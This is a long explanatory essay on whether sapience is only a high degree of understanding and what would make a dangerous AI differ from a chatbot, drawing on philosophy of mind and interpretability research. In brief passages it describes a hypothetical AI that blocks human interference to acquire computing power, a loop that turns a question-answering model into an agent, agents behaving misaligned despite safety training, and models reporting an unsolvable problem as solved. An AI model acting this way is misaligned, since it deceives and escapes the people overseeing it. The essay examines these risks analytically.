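# Is sapience just enough understanding, and what would separate a chatbot from a dangerous AI?

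## What the question asks and the words it uses

Sapience is reflective, self-aware intelligence that can weigh reasons and examine its own thinking. The word comes from the Latin for being wise, as does the species name *Homo sapiens*. Seth Herd, a researcher with a background in computational cognitive neuroscience, proposed a technical use for it in *Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* (2023), a post on the web forum LessWrong. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) had long used the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Herd argued that it had come to cover both systems that only do many kinds of task and systems that also pursue goals, understand their own situation and teach themselves new things. He suggested calling the second kind, which he considers the dangerous kind, "sapient AI".

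The proposal rests on Herd's claim that understanding, as people practise it, is an activity of testing and improving one's grasp of something, and that this activity brings self-awareness and agency with it. If he is right, a chatbot that became good enough at this kind of understanding might turn into something very unlike a chatbot. This raises the questions of whether sapience is only a high degree of understanding and what would make a dangerous AI different in kind from a chatbot.

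### The dispute over the term

One commenter under the post saw no need for a new word and blamed the confusion on sentences that leave out the people doing the work. For example, "AI can now design cities" credits a machine with the work of city planners, who actually use a machine-learning system to analyse survey data on, for instance, which street designs are safest. The commenter thought some of the fear of robots taking over would fade if writers credited the people.

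Herd replied that he hates jargon too, and he did not defend the sentence about cities. He was concerned about later systems. An AI that answers how to design a city better remains a planner's aid. But an AI with the goal of designing a better city might keep people from interfering so that it could get as much computing power as possible, which the very best design would require. He conceded that if AGI never had goals of its own, most of the fear should die down.

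So the two hardly disagreed about the AI of 2023. The harder problem for Herd is that an AI that answers questions and one that pursues goals may be nearly the same program. In *What's a better term now that "AGI" is too vague?* (2024), he described a short way to turn the first into the second. Someone asks a capable question-answering system what it would do if it were a self-aware being with certain goals, passes the answers to software that carries them out, feeds the results back in, and asks again. In the same post he compared a dangerous tool to a nuclear weapon, which goes off because a person makes a decision or a mistake, and a dangerous agent to a hungry tiger, which works out how to reach its prey. But he allowed that no sharp line separates tools from agents, since a system built only to answer may have implicit goals.

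Herd's criticism of the term "AGI" has held up better than his proposed solution. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) collects competing definitions. One of OpenAI's requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind's requires at least human capability at most cognitive tasks and leaves out autonomy. These differences mattered little when AI was far from meeting any of the definitions. AI abilities have since grown so unevenly that systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others. This is why serious people could announce in 2025, and again in 2026, that AGI had arrived, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

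Herd's history of the word is less secure, because the ambiguity seems to be nearly as old as the term. He says that the original usage included agency and self-improvement, and that economists and pundits later dropped them. An early definition by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, which Toner quotes, supports him, since it calls for a program that controls itself autonomously and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, named generality as what existing AI lacked, and Toner recalls that the word "general" was meant as a contrast with narrow programs such as spam filters.

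Herd himself called "sapient AI" too vague in 2024. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *Is there actually a reason to use the term AGI/ASI anymore?* (2025), he gave "takeover-capable AI" as one of his recent preferences. He explained that his attempts at a definition had become tied to a theory about which abilities will make AI transformative, and other people have other theories. This is a problem because if "sapient" is defined as understanding plus self-awareness plus agency, then saying that sapient AI has goals only repeats the definition. The definitions should leave open whether these three things occur together.

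### Working definitions

In the thin sense used here, understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on each other well enough to answer new questions about it. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, especially to feel pleasure or pain. A mouse that feels pain is sentient but, on most views, not sapient, though science fiction often uses the two words interchangeably. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe sapience roughly as a set of capacities that go with higher intelligence, such as self-awareness and being an agent that responds to reasons. Other accounts leave out agency, and some add wisdom, meaning good judgment about problems that have no calculable answer.

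General intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and to learn to solve new ones, across many domains. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's illustration, a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to build what the other does, while a human who watches them can learn to build both. Agency is choosing actions for their expected effects, in pursuit of a goal. *AGI (disambiguation)*, a history of the term, quotes the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who characterised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition includes agency, so it rules out intelligence without agency from the start.

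In the second question, a dangerous AI means a system that could cause catastrophic harm by its own actions, against the wishes of the people responsible for it. This definition doesn't cover the harm a chatbot does by telling a poisoner which poison to buy, because the poisoner chooses the goal and carries out the poisoning.

### How one model becomes a chatbot or an agent

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. Developers give it an enormous quantity of text and train it to predict each next fragment. After the words "the capital of France is", for example, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*,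 which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* gets smaller. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. It may well respond to a question with more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

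In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier gains in ability came largely from bigger models and more initial training, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

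After all this, the model still turns an input into an output. A developer makes a chatbot by putting a chat window in front of the model. The model generates a reply to a person's message piece by piece, then does nothing more until the person writes again. A chatbot in the strict sense takes no actions beyond its replies.

A developer makes an AI agent by surrounding a model with scaffolding, which is ordinary software that connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. Suppose a user asks for a better bus network for a town. The model generates text that the scaffolding recognises as a command, perhaps to download the current timetable. The scaffolding executes the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses that result to generate the next command, perhaps to run a traffic simulation and later to write a file of new routes. The loop continues until the model's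 output marks the task as finished, or a person or a preset limit stops it. None of this requires changing the network's weights. A companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the abilities of such agents into perception, planning, memory and execution. Roughly speaking, the model contributes most of the planning, and the scaffolding makes the other three possible.

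AI agents vary widely in how independently they act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, counts a system only if it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, separates autonomy, how much an agent acts without its user's involvement, from capability, how well it does on tests. It adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous and that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. A high score may therefore reflect skill more than independence.

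The meaning of "current chatbots" has changed since 2023. Back then, it mostly meant models that answered from what they had learned in training, and web search and other tools were recent additions. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the product ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. They also list ChatGPT Agent as an AI agent. Someone who wrote in 2023 that chatbots cannot act in the world may therefore not disagree with someone who says that the tool-using assistants of 2026 can.

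### Which system is the question about?

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish such claims. It treats the question "does it understand?" as incomplete until someone has said which system is meant and what it is supposed to understand. The paper describes four levels at which one can specify the system, each with a human counterpart.

| Level | What the system includes | Human counterpart |
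|---|---|---|
| Base | A general technique or architecture, such as language models as a class | The human species |
| Trained | A particular model after training, with its weights frozen | Graduates of a particular language school |
| Embedded | A trained model with resources it can draw on while running, such as tools, the internet or a person's instructions | Graduates with pencil and paper |
| Distributed | Models, people and resources taken together as one unit | The scientific community |

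The claim that language models do not understand language is a base-level claim about an entire class, and one model's failure on one test is weak evidence for it. At the distributed level, a unit may understand something that none of its members understands, as a research community may understand a subject too large for any one scientist. Chen and colleagues admit that the levels can be hard to tell apart. Many products that look like one trained model route each query to one of several models or tool settings, and if the maker keeps the design secret, outside researchers may have to work at whatever level they can observe.

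A strict chatbot is close to a bare trained system, an agent is an embedded one, and a group of agents with their human supervisors is a distributed one. A chatbot and an agent can use exactly the same trained model, so not every difference in their behaviour comes from a difference in what the model understands.

### Three ways to read "just enough understanding"

On the identity reading, sapience is just a high degree of understanding, as being tall is just having a lot of height. This is the strongest version of the claim and the easiest to refute. One coherent description of a being that understands a great deal but is not sapient would be enough, even if no such being exists.

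That kind of counterexample does not refute the by-product reading. On this reading, sapience is something further that understanding reliably produces, as a large enough fire produces smoke, even though one can imagine a fire without any. A mechanism linking the two would support the reading, together with actual cases in which self-awareness or responsiveness to reasons grew as understanding grew. A series of real systems in which understanding kept growing but these other traits did not appear would count against it.

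A third possibility is that sapience requires something no amount of understanding can provide, such as self-awareness, goals, or some concern for the common good. Anyone who holds this view has to name the missing ingredient and explain why understanding cannot supply it. If this reading is right, developers could keep improving what a chatbot understands and withhold that ingredient, whereas on the other two readings the same improvements would build sapience whether developers meant to or not.

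Herd's answer depends on what "understanding" means. For the active kind, he holds something close to the by-product reading, since he suspects that these abilities are so closely related that an AI with only some of them would be harder to build than one with all of them. But he also grants that language models use concepts remarkably well without any such active process. He therefore thinks that understanding in the thin sense is not enough for sapience, which also requires actively testing and improving one's own understanding.

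### What a "qualitative difference" could be

The second question is also ambiguous. People who say that a dangerous AI would differ qualitatively from a chatbot could mean a new component, a threshold effect or a change of circumstances.

The plainest case of a difference in kind is a new component. It is a difference in kind in the strict sense because a system either has the component or lacks it. For example, a rowing boat with a motor has a part that other rowing boats lack. In AI, the candidates include a memory that lasts from one task to the next and the ability to keep learning after training.

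A threshold effect in AI would be a large change in what a system can do that results from gradual growth in its underlying abilities. Similarly, heated water warms gradually and then, at 100 °C at sea level, turns to steam without gaining any new component. Toner observes that people often use "AGI" to predict such a phase change, and she asks them to name the milestone and say why it would trigger one. Her examples include AI that does all of AI research and AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips. In the research example, the reasoning is presumably that people's speed limits progress as long as they must do even a tenth of the work, and that this limit disappears once AI does all of it.

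A driving licence lets a learner drive alone without making her a better driver. In the same way, a company can give an unchanged model write access to a computer, a bank account or permission to act without approval. Some evidence suggests that such circumstances matter a good deal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites two studies. In an evaluation on 750 tasks for systems that control a body, the design of the agent affected safety more than the choice of the model inside it. In the other study, safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour once models moved from chat to acting as agents. Neither result concerns catastrophe, so they suggest that circumstances matter but do not show that circumstances alone could make a chatbot dangerous in the sense at issue.

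Bostrom and Yudkowsky also use the phrase "qualitatively different", but they use it to describe the engineers' problem. A toaster's designer can picture bread and a heating element and make that combination safe, though a cloth in the slot may still catch fire. Nobody can list in advance the situations a general intelligence will meet, so its designers must have it work out for itself which consequences would be harmful. A new component, a threshold or a wider field of action could change the problem in this way.

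The three kinds of difference also overlap in practice. The examiner grants the licence because the learner's skill has passed a certain point, and a company may well widen a model's permissions for the same reason, so crossing a threshold and a change of circumstances can happen together. Whether a tool counts as a component or a circumstance depends on which system is being described. Web access is a circumstance of the trained model but a component of the larger system in which the model is embedded.

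## What it is to understand something, and whether language models do

A language model that explains gravity correctly may contain something like the law of falling bodies, or it may only have stored many sentences about gravity. Two people can agree on every answer the model gives and still disagree about whether it understands gravity, because they have different accounts of what understanding is. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, the thing to be understood. A model might understand one target, such as the meanings of English words, without understanding another, such as English syntax. Chen and colleagues sort accounts of this relation into two main families.

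On a model-based account, understanding something consists in having the right internal states, such as a representation whose structure matches that of the thing understood. On an ability-based account, it consists in being able to do things like make predictions, solve problems or answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use belongs to the ability-based family. Either account can include a further requirement. Some philosophers require the right causal history, meaning that the thing understood helped to produce the representation or ability, and some require conscious experience.

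The account of understanding we choose also determines what a test score means. A good score may be part of understanding if understanding is an ability, but it is only a sign of understanding, and sometimes a misleading one, if understanding is something inside the system.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a finite table of observed distances and gets 83% of the inputs right in a test. EQUATION computes *d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. It gets 76% right in the same test, and misses the rest because the objects fell through air and the formula ignores air resistance.

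If understanding is just the score, LOOK-UP understands falling better than EQUATION. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands it better because it represents how distance depends on time, so that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers, from which a person could work out that relationship.

An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if the ability includes handling new cases. Suppose LOOK-UP's table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, which is roughly right for a heavy object. LOOK-UP has no entry and returns nothing. A programmer could add a rule for estimating values between entries, but that rule would contain part of the dependence of distance on time, so the program would no longer be a bare table.

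The further requirements are harder to apply. LOOK-UP's numbers come directly from real objects falling through air, so someone who cares about causal history might say that it understands a narrow target, namely how those objects fall in those conditions. EQUATION could be said to understand the wider target of gravity if measurements also shaped it at some point. Requiring experience doesn't distinguish the programs, since presumably neither has any.

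Both core accounts have a weak point. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she commonly misapplied it, most people would hesitate to say that she understands the law, so encoding it seems not to be enough if she can't use it properly. On an ability-based account, we have to infer a general ability from a finite number of answers, and it is hard to say how general that ability is. EQUATION's success with objects in a vacuum could show an understanding of falling objects or only of objects falling in a vacuum. Test scores also become weaker evidence once developers train a system to do well on that test. The thin sense of understanding, grasping how parts depend on each other well enough to answer new questions, draws on both accounts, and the evidence about language models is easiest to interpret with both in mind.

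### The Chinese Room and Block's machine

Philosophers were arguing about whether correct answers are enough for understanding long before language models existed. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass him messages in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the instructions to write a fluent reply. The people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does nothing the man doesn't do, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

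The best-known objection to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system that includes the book and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics replied that a man who ran such a large program in his head might contain a second understander whose thoughts he couldn't access. Neither side has a test that would settle this, and they disagree largely about which system the question refers to.

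Other critics thought the room lacked contact with the world. They proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so the program could connect the character for "tree" with trees. Searle replied that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols that he doesn't understand.

In 1981, Ned Block attacked ability-based accounts more directly by imagining a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length, say an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and returns the next line. Its conversation would pass for a person's, but Block held that the machine has no intelligence of its own and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the people who compiled the conversations.

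Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation had only 100 steps and only ten sensible continuations at each, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't affect Block's conceptual point, which needs only a machine that can be described coherently. But it matters for real systems, because a program that responds well to a vast range of new inputs, with a memory far too small to list them, has to exploit regularities of some kind.

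That leaves open which regularities language models rely on. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptical view that these models are real-world approximations of Block's machine, relying on counts of which words follow which or on a large collection of shallow rules of thumb. This is a claim about what happens inside the network, so researchers can test it by looking there.

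### Do understanding and meaning need contact with the world, or consciousness?

The robot objection reappears in the debate about grounding. Some critics argue that a model trained on text cannot understand words, because it has never seen or touched what they refer to, or because it has no intention to communicate. Defenders answer that the model is connected to the world through people. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people can refer to him because a chain of speakers leads back to him. In the same way, a model's use of "strawberry" traces back to writers who had eaten strawberries.

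*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand for grounding altogether. It follows the linguist Mańczak, for whom a language is the totality of its texts and frequency is its organising principle. On this view, critics who ask for grounded meaning assume a theory of language that the success of the models has put in doubt. The paper adds that the models are imperfect tools because they *only* model language. This is a significant concession, because someone could accept that a model has mastered English and still ask whether it understands bridges, medicine or itself.

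Causal history seems to matter most for understanding particular people. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with another person, Alex B., would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but they never took place. If the therapist understands Alex and not Alex B., the difference can only be its history. Yet it would predict Alex B. just as well, so this sort of history seems to matter little for what an AI system can do, including the harm it can cause.

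Philosophers also disagree on whether understanding requires consciousness. The view that it does is most plausible when the thing to be understood is itself an experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't felt it. But perhaps being in love is how people form a good model of love, and the model itself is the understanding. The feeling of having understood something is also a poor guide to whether one has. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can still gain something from seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. It is hard to say whether the picture adds a new kind of understanding or only makes the old one easier to use. For things like street maps and falling objects, the idea that understanding requires consciousness has little intuitive appeal.

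### What researchers have found inside the models

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers and look for the mechanism behind each. The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, means connecting different appearances of the same thing. Here they rely on a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs in response to many different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. The pattern reaches its full strength only for that bridge. Such a pattern is called a feature, and it is a direction in the space of the network's possible activations.

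To test whether the feature affected the model's answers or merely accompanied talk of the bridge, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model had previously answered questions about its physical form by saying that it was an AI and had none, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues identified millions of other features, some as abstract as transport infrastructure. Beckmann and Queloz consider these features analogous to human concepts, partly because the network also links them to one another, as someone who grasps the concept "bachelor" links it to "man" and "unmarried". Philosophers such as Robert Brandom think that having a concept consists in having links of this kind. The features were found using a second network called a sparse autoencoder, and researchers still debate how reliably this method picks out the features the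 model uses.

The middle tier is understanding the state of the world, including how it changes. The main evidence comes from Othello, a game on an 8 × 8 board in which a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs turns them all over. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had removed from the training data. Removing that opening excluded a quarter of all possible games. Legal moves are hard to work out from the list alone, because a single move can change the colour of many discs.

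To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the team used probes, which are small programs that predict a fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear. The researchers take the activations as a list of numbers **x** and fit a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* so that **w** · **x** + *b* is positive if, say, a certain square is empty and negative if it isn't. They then test the probe on positions they didn't use to fit it. Linear probes did poorly, but more complex ones predicted the state of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

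*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, largely answered the objection that a complex probe may be computing the board itself, by showing that linear probes are enough. The team guessed that the model represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Using those categories, 64 linear probes, one per square, recovered the board almost perfectly. Both teams also altered the board inside the network, for instance by switching a disc's colour. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, so it was using what the probes had found.

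Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout, and found that the models had learned similar features. But Othello's board is simple to represent, with 64 squares, three possible states for each, and no hidden information. Nanda's team also found that the model relied less on its internal board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few empty squares are left.

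Beckmann and Queloz put principled understanding at the top of the hierarchy, meaning the grasp of a rule that ties many facts together. Their first sign of it is grokking, in which a network that has long only memorised its examples suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. In effect, it starts as LOOK-UP and ends as something closer to EQUATION. But Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model can contain these compact mechanisms alongside memorised fragments and rules of thumb, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which of them produced it.

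### The taxi model and its street map

The Othello results suggested that a model which always moves legally has probably learned the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed why that inference is risky. If players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will move legally in more than 99% of positions.

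They then trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with noise added, and one from random wanderings. All three chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time. For pairs of places it had not seen in training, the shortest-route model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

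Their stricter test compares two taxis that reach the same corner by different roads and have the same destination. The same onward routes are open to both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each. The shortest-route model did so 10% of the time, the noisy-route model 5% and the random-route model 50%. The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions, and it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they forced the shortest-route model to take detours, by replacing 10% of turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%.

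This example now needs correcting. For two years it was a standard case of skill without understanding, and Chen and colleagues cite it as a challenge to model-based understanding, but in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the random-route model. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the model's record of the taxi's location to a corner next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model then chose the right turn from the new position in more than half of the trials.

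The illegal turns came mostly from the model losing track of the taxi's location. The model represents thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. The signal for the current intersection weakens when a long ride is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training, and the signal for a wrong intersection can then become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. A driver who knows the city but has lost count of the blocks would make similar mistakes.

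This defence works for only one of the three models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1% in the noisy one, and under heavy detours these models almost never reached their destination. The model that was best at finding short routes thus had one of the worst maps. Vafa's team had earlier read the current corner from both models in over 90% of examples, however, so the figures depend a good deal on the method. Beckmann and Queloz had also already argued that language models have forms of understanding, and independent researchers have yet to confirm the new analysis.

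Othello models show the same surprising result. Li's team trained one model on randomly generated games and another on championship games. In the championship model, distant squares also influenced the choice of move, which Beckmann and Queloz take as a sign that it grasps the board as a connected whole. But when Vafa and colleagues tested both models, the championship model failed to treat different openings that led to the same position as equivalent, and its play broke down as soon as they forced unexpected moves on it. The model trained on random games did almost perfectly. Varied examples may be better than expert ones for learning a coherent model of a small world.

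Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it accepted the same further clues for both only about a fifth of the time. Given the correction to the taxi result, this inconsistency doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked a coherent picture of the seats, since it may have had one and used it unreliably.

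### Potemkin understanding

Exams for people are short because people go wrong in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two questions expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation. An interpretation of a concept marks every possible statement or example as valid or invalid. A set of questions is a keystone if any *human* interpretation that gets those questions right is correct everywhere. A model may have an interpretation that no person would have, so it can answer all the keystone questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

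The team asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to apply the concept. The models failed 40% of the time when producing an example, and just as often when editing one. When judging whether a given example fitted, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

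These numbers are good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a student. It is less certain that the models' errors are as inhuman as the paper's definition requires. Mancoridis and colleagues support that claim with examples of mistakes that no competent person would make, rather than with scores from a human comparison group. Some of the test material came from Reddit, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy fail to spot it in a message there.

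The team also tested whether models are consistent by having each one produce an example of a concept and later judge whether its own example was one. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while two models trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. This large difference suggests that much of the incoherence was specific to particular models. DeepSeek-R1 didn't do as well on everything, though, since it still failed 52% of the editing tasks.

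### How well the older results hold

All the models in the Potemkin study are now at least a year and a half old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current ones, so its failure rates are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The point about exams and the lesson of the 1,000-row grid don't depend on any particular model. The Othello result also still holds, because one clear case is enough to show that training on sequences *can* produce an internal model of what the sequences describe. It doesn't show that a given chatbot has such a model of a given subject.

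More recent work suggests that models still don't always use what they grasp. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a doctoral thesis, found that a model might judge "a person breathing" plausible and "a dentist breathing" implausible. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models as recent as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and its main finding is that models can notice that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. It is odd to call this a lack of understanding, since the model has detected the relevant fact. Like the taxi model, it has the information but doesn't act on it, though the cause may be quite different.

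Some networks build structured representations of what their data describe and use them, so on the evidence so far, the sceptical view that language models only count words on a huge scale is wrong as a general claim. It is much less clear how widely and reliably the models in chatbots do this, and the answer probably varies by subject within one model.

### How much understanding would be enough?

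Understanding comes in degrees, but what counts as more of it depends on the account, so we can't treat it as a single quantity and ask how much makes a being sapient. On a model-based account, a system that contains Newton's laws understands the planets more deeply than one that contains only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means succeeding at more tasks or in less familiar conditions. A closer causal connection or richer experience could also count as deeper understanding.

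These rankings can conflict. LOOK-UP does better than EQUATION on the test but worse on the new input. The shortest-route taxi model finds better routes than the random-route model on an ordinary day but has a much worse map. Which of the two understands Manhattan better *overall* depends on how much a good map is worth compared with a short ride, and the facts about the models don't settle that. Comparing understanding across different targets is even harder. Perhaps a person who understands her friends well and chemistry badly has more understanding than a person who understands chemistry well and her friends badly, but it is hard to see what would make this so.

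The claim that sapience lies at the top of the scale of understanding has no clear meaning until someone specifies the scale. If the top means deep understanding of everything, no human is sapient, since everyone is ignorant of most subjects. A more promising version would require understanding of particular things, such as one's own thinking, one's situation, other people, and the reasons for and against an action. It would also need a standard for how reliably a system must use that understanding, since a system can represent something accurately and still make mistakes. Herd's active understanding adds a different kind of requirement, because it concerns what a system does to improve its understanding rather than how good that understanding already is.

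Restated in this way, the claim no longer implies that a chatbot gets closer to sapience whenever it understands more. A model could come to understand protein folding better than any biochemist without understanding its own reasoning any better. "Just more understanding" would then cover both improving a system's understanding of things it already understands and giving it an understanding of something new, such as its own reasoning. More of the first may not be enough to produce the second.

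## What sapience adds to understanding in philosophers' accounts

Philosophers disagree about whether sapience adds something to understanding or is only a richer form of it. Robert Brandom treats sapience as the understanding of concepts, but sets a demanding, social standard for understanding one. Daniel Dennett thought that comprehension develops by degrees from abilities that don't require it.

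### The parrot and the reporter

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom asks what separates a person who reports that something is red from a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Both respond reliably. So does a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom finds it uninformative to say that only the person is aware of what she is saying, until someone explains what that awareness consists in.

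His explanation comes from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who published *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* in 1956. For Sellars, a response expresses a concept only if it plays a role in reasoning. The person can tell that "That's red" follows from "That's scarlet", implies "That's coloured" and rules out "That's green". The parrot makes no such connections. The person's skill is practical, so she doesn't need to be able to state any rules. But she can't have it for one concept alone, because part of grasping "red" is connecting it with "scarlet", "green" and "coloured".

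Most of these inferences don't depend on formal logic. The inference from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" is good because of the content of "west" and "east". Sellars denied that people who reason this way silently rely on an extra premise that would make the inference formally valid. Getting such inferences right is part of having the concepts.

A good language model draws inferences of this kind all the time. But Brandom also requires that speakers be answerable for what they say. Without that requirement, his would be an ability-based account of understanding, and models would do fairly well on it.

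### Commitments and entitlements

In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom describes an assertion as a claim to authority that brings a responsibility with it. Suppose Ana tells a lorry driver that the old bridge is closed. She has committed herself to that claim and to whatever follows from it, for instance that he can't take the short route. Her entitlement to the claim is a separate matter, and she has it if she read the notice at the bridge this morning. The driver may plan his route on her word, and if his boss objects, he can send the boss to Ana for the reason.

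The boss then says he saw lorries crossing at noon. His claim is incompatible with Ana's, which for Brandom means that commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. She has to withdraw her claim or explain what he saw. If she does neither, she remains committed to something she is no longer entitled to say. Each of the three keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to, much as players keep score. Brandom calls this practice the game of giving and asking for reasons. On his account, someone understands a claim to the extent that she knows how making it would change the score.

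This excludes some practices that look like language. Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one. Brandom classes this exchange as vocal but not yet verbal, because neither person can give or ask for a reason.

The account also explains one kind of self-awareness. Someone who calls Leo a lion has committed herself to his being a mammal, even if she never thinks about it. Once her language contains the word "if", she can say that if anything is a lion, then it is a mammal. This states a rule that she was only following before, and other people can now dispute it. Brandom calls this semantic self-consciousness, and it has nothing to do with feelings. In his discussion of Sellars, he describes the difference between the parrot and the observer as one between sentience and sapience.

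Other philosophers have questioned the normative and linguistic parts of Brandom's theory. He compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison can't be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion. If it isn't, a speaker might have commitments without a community that enforces them, which would make it easier for a machine to have some. *Brandom and the brutes*, a paper in *Synthese*, finds no good reason to deny that creatures without language can have thoughts about the world. A jay that moves its food after another jay has watched it hide the food seems to have drawn some sort of conclusion, though it can't give reasons for it.

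### Dennett's competence without comprehension

Dennett began with competence that doesn't require understanding. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that it will then get all the food, but the chick doesn't have to know this. Natural selection favoured cuckoos that behaved this way. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona with a similar outline. No termite has a plan, whereas Gaudí had drawings and could explain them. But Gaudí's brain consisted of billions of cells that understood churches no better than termites understand mounds. His comprehension must have come from the way these cells were organised.

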